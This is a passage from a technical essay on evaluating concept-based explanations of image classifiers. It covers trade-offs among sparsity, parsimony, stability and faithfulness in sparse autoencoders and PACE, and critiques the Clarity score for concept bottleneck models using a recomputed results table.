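The bound doesn't apply to reruns, because the classifier stays the same while the dictionary changes. Older results still suggested a trade-off between accuracy and stability across reruns. In Fel and colleagues' comparison on DINOv2, the NMF methods were stable but inaccurate, the TopK SAE was accurate but unstable, and a basic SAE fell between them on both measures. The relaxed archetypal SAE was then as stable as the NMF methods and nearly as accurate as the TopK SAE. Even if near-duplicate concepts inflate its stability score, nothing in the mathematics requires accurate dictionaries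 to change from run to run.

### Sparsity and parsimony

A larger dictionary can describe each image with fewer concepts. Suppose every patch contains at least one of stripes, mane and grass, and all seven combinations occur. A dictionary of three concepts describes these patches with 1.7 active concepts on average. A dictionary of seven, with separate entries for combinations such as "striped mane on grass", needs one active concept per patch. With ten such features, a dictionary of 10 concepts has about five active at a time, and reducing that to one takes 1,023 concepts.

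This conflict is unavoidable, since a dictionary that describes every patch with one concept needs an entry for every combination. The shorter explanation still takes about as much information to specify, because picking one entry out of 1,023 takes about ten yes-or-no answers, as does saying whether each of ten features is present. With the larger dictionary, the reader doesn't have to go through a list but has to know what many more entries mean. It is also harder to see which part of a combination matters. "Striped mane on grass" adds 6 to the zebra logit, and a reader would have to look up "mane on grass", which adds 2, to find out that the stripes account for 4.

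Sparsity and parsimony conflict only when there are more combinations of features than basic features. The two examples that Wang and colleagues use to distinguish the properties don't show this conflict. In the first, deleting the redundant concept doesn't make any explanation longer. In the second, each image mixes two of the three concepts, and replacing those concepts with the three mixtures would give one concept per image and still only three in total. The conflict would appear if three more images each contained one of the original concepts alone, because describing all six images with one concept each would then take six concepts.

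The severity of the conflict in practice depends on what the extra concepts in a larger SAE represent. Some may be real features that a small dictionary missed, such as spots on a leopard, and these make explanations both shorter and more accurate. Others may only be names for combinations of features. Researchers could measure how common each kind is by using rendered scenes with known features. They would train SAEs of several sizes to the same level of prediction error, then check whether each new concept responds to one feature or only to several together. If most were combinations, explanations would be shorter mainly because several features had been given a single name, and a smaller dictionary would be better for anyone who has to check it.

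### The case for having all five

Wang and colleagues are more optimistic and present PACE as the first general method to satisfy all five properties. Of the six methods they compared, PACE had the best average scores for faithfulness, stability and sparsity, which shows that the other five methods left room to improve all three at once. But the properties may still conflict, because improving one of PACE's scores further might lower another.

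Detecting such a conflict requires varying the settings, but every published PACE score comes from a dictionary of 100 concepts. The paper's definition of parsimony suggests that methods with an adjustable number of concepts could use fewer while doing as well on the other properties, but Wang and colleagues give no results for this. They do report that smaller dictionaries missed significant concepts in preliminary runs, which instead suggests a conflict between parsimony and faithfulness.

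PACE would be well suited to tracing the trade-off curves, because it already has a separate control for most of the properties. The number of concepts sets parsimony, and the parameter of the Dirichlet prior affects sparsity. Giving adjustable weights to the terms for the predicted label and the altered copy would turn PACE's objective into the kind of mixture Tadesse and colleagues use. One could then vary each control, leaving out the predicted label on test images, and see which scores fall as others rise. The optimistic view would gain support if all the scores stayed close to their best in some range of settings.

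Even that result would need a check on what the concepts mean. An explanation that only encodes the predicted label explains nothing, but it has nearly perfect scores for faithfulness, stability and sparsity, and it can have a small dictionary.

If some conflicts remain, the best compromise depends on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite studies in which people auditing a model did better with faithful explanations, even complex ones, while people predicting how it would respond to a changed input did better with stable ones. Smooth explanations helped most with finding a model's biases. These studies used explanations that score input features, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with concept explanations.

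### What a single score hides

Another response to conflicting properties is to combine them into one number, as Panousis and Marcos do with their Clarity score for concept bottleneck models:

Clarity = 3 / (1/accuracy + 1/precision + 1/sparsity)

Precision here is the share of active concepts that are actually present. The score is a harmonic mean, so a very low value for any one of the three makes the score low.

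A harmonic mean has a clear advantage over a weighted sum such as the Trust Score in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026). The Trust Score is αR + βF, where R measures how little an explanation changes under noise, F measures fidelity, and the weights add up to 1. Some explainers occasionally give every feature an importance of zero. The framework handles this by adding a tiny constant to each importance before rescaling, so an explanation that was blank both before and after the noise would be unchanged and get a perfect R. With equal weights, its Trust Score would be 0.5 even if its fidelity were zero, while a harmonic mean would give it 0.

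Bottlenecks with similar Clarity scores can still differ greatly. The table compares five of the bottlenecks that Panousis and Marcos tested on bird photographs. The last column gives Clarity, calculated with their formula from the published accuracy, precision and sparsity.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Sparsity | Published Clarity | Clarity from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their model, with a learned on-off switch for each concept | 77.5% | 53.8% | 96.6% | 0.717 | 0.717 |
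| Standard bottleneck | 61.7% | 65.3% | 93.6% | 0.635 | 0.711 |
| Bottleneck limited to the top 32 concepts | 60.7% | 54.7% | 90.0% | 0.567 | 0.654 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 55.5% | 10.9% | 83.2% | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 74.1% | 0.06% | 90.2% | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The published Clarity scores for the standard bottleneck and the bottleneck limited to 32 concepts are lower than the formula gives. The standard bottleneck's 0.635 is the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision alone. Including sparsity, as in the new model's score, raises it to 0.711, and the new model's lead almost disappears. The scores are then nearly equal even though the new model classifies about 16 percentage points more of the birds correctly, while the standard one is more often right about the concepts it shows, by 11 to 12 points. Someone sorting photographs would probably prefer the new model, and someone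 studying the explanations the standard one.

The label-free bottleneck's precision of 0.06% is far worse than chance. About a tenth of the attributes are present in a typical bird photograph, so choosing concepts at random would give a precision of about 10%. Such a low precision may point to a mistake in matching the model's concepts to the labels, but the combined score doesn't distinguish that from a very bad model.

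Clarity also covers few of the properties PACE requires. It includes sparsity but not stability, parsimony or multiple levels. Its precision term compares the concepts with human labels, which doesn't show how much the prediction depended on each concept. This term also doesn't penalise omissions. A bottleneck that showed only four concepts per image reached a precision of 80%, although the example photographs in Panousis and Marcos's paper have around 30 attributes each. They consider such partial descriptions acceptable, which is reasonable for a short explanation.

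Panousis and Marcos's main evidence for Clarity is a study with 50 participants. Each participant looked at the active concepts for 30 images and rated, from −2 to 2, how likely the model was to have classified each image correctly. A model's average rating, which they call trust, had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision alone, and −0.47 with accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was not statistically significant.

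These correlations seem to rest on only eight models, so the difference between 0.97 and 0.94 means little. The models also fall into two groups. Those trained on labelled attributes averaged 0.79 for trust and 0.56 for Clarity, while those with concepts from CLIP averaged −0.03 for trust and 0.25 for Clarity. Almost any score that separated the two groups would correlate strongly with trust. More importantly, the correlation doesn't show that the trust was justified. If anything, participants gave higher ratings to the less accurate models.

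Panousis and Marcos reply to part of this criticism in advance. They intend Clarity as a basic check that a model hasn't failed on any of the three counts, not as a way of navigating trade-offs. They also report that the correlation with trust stays high under many different weights. But a minimum for each component would catch failures more directly. One could require, say, 70% accuracy and 50% precision, and see which requirement a model failed.

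The study's ratings could provide a better test. Participants judged whether each classification was right, and the researchers know which ones were. Counting how often participants trusted correct classifications and distrusted wrong ones would show whether Clarity helps people rely on a model appropriately. If precision alone predicted appropriate reliance just as well, there would be little reason to combine the three numbers.
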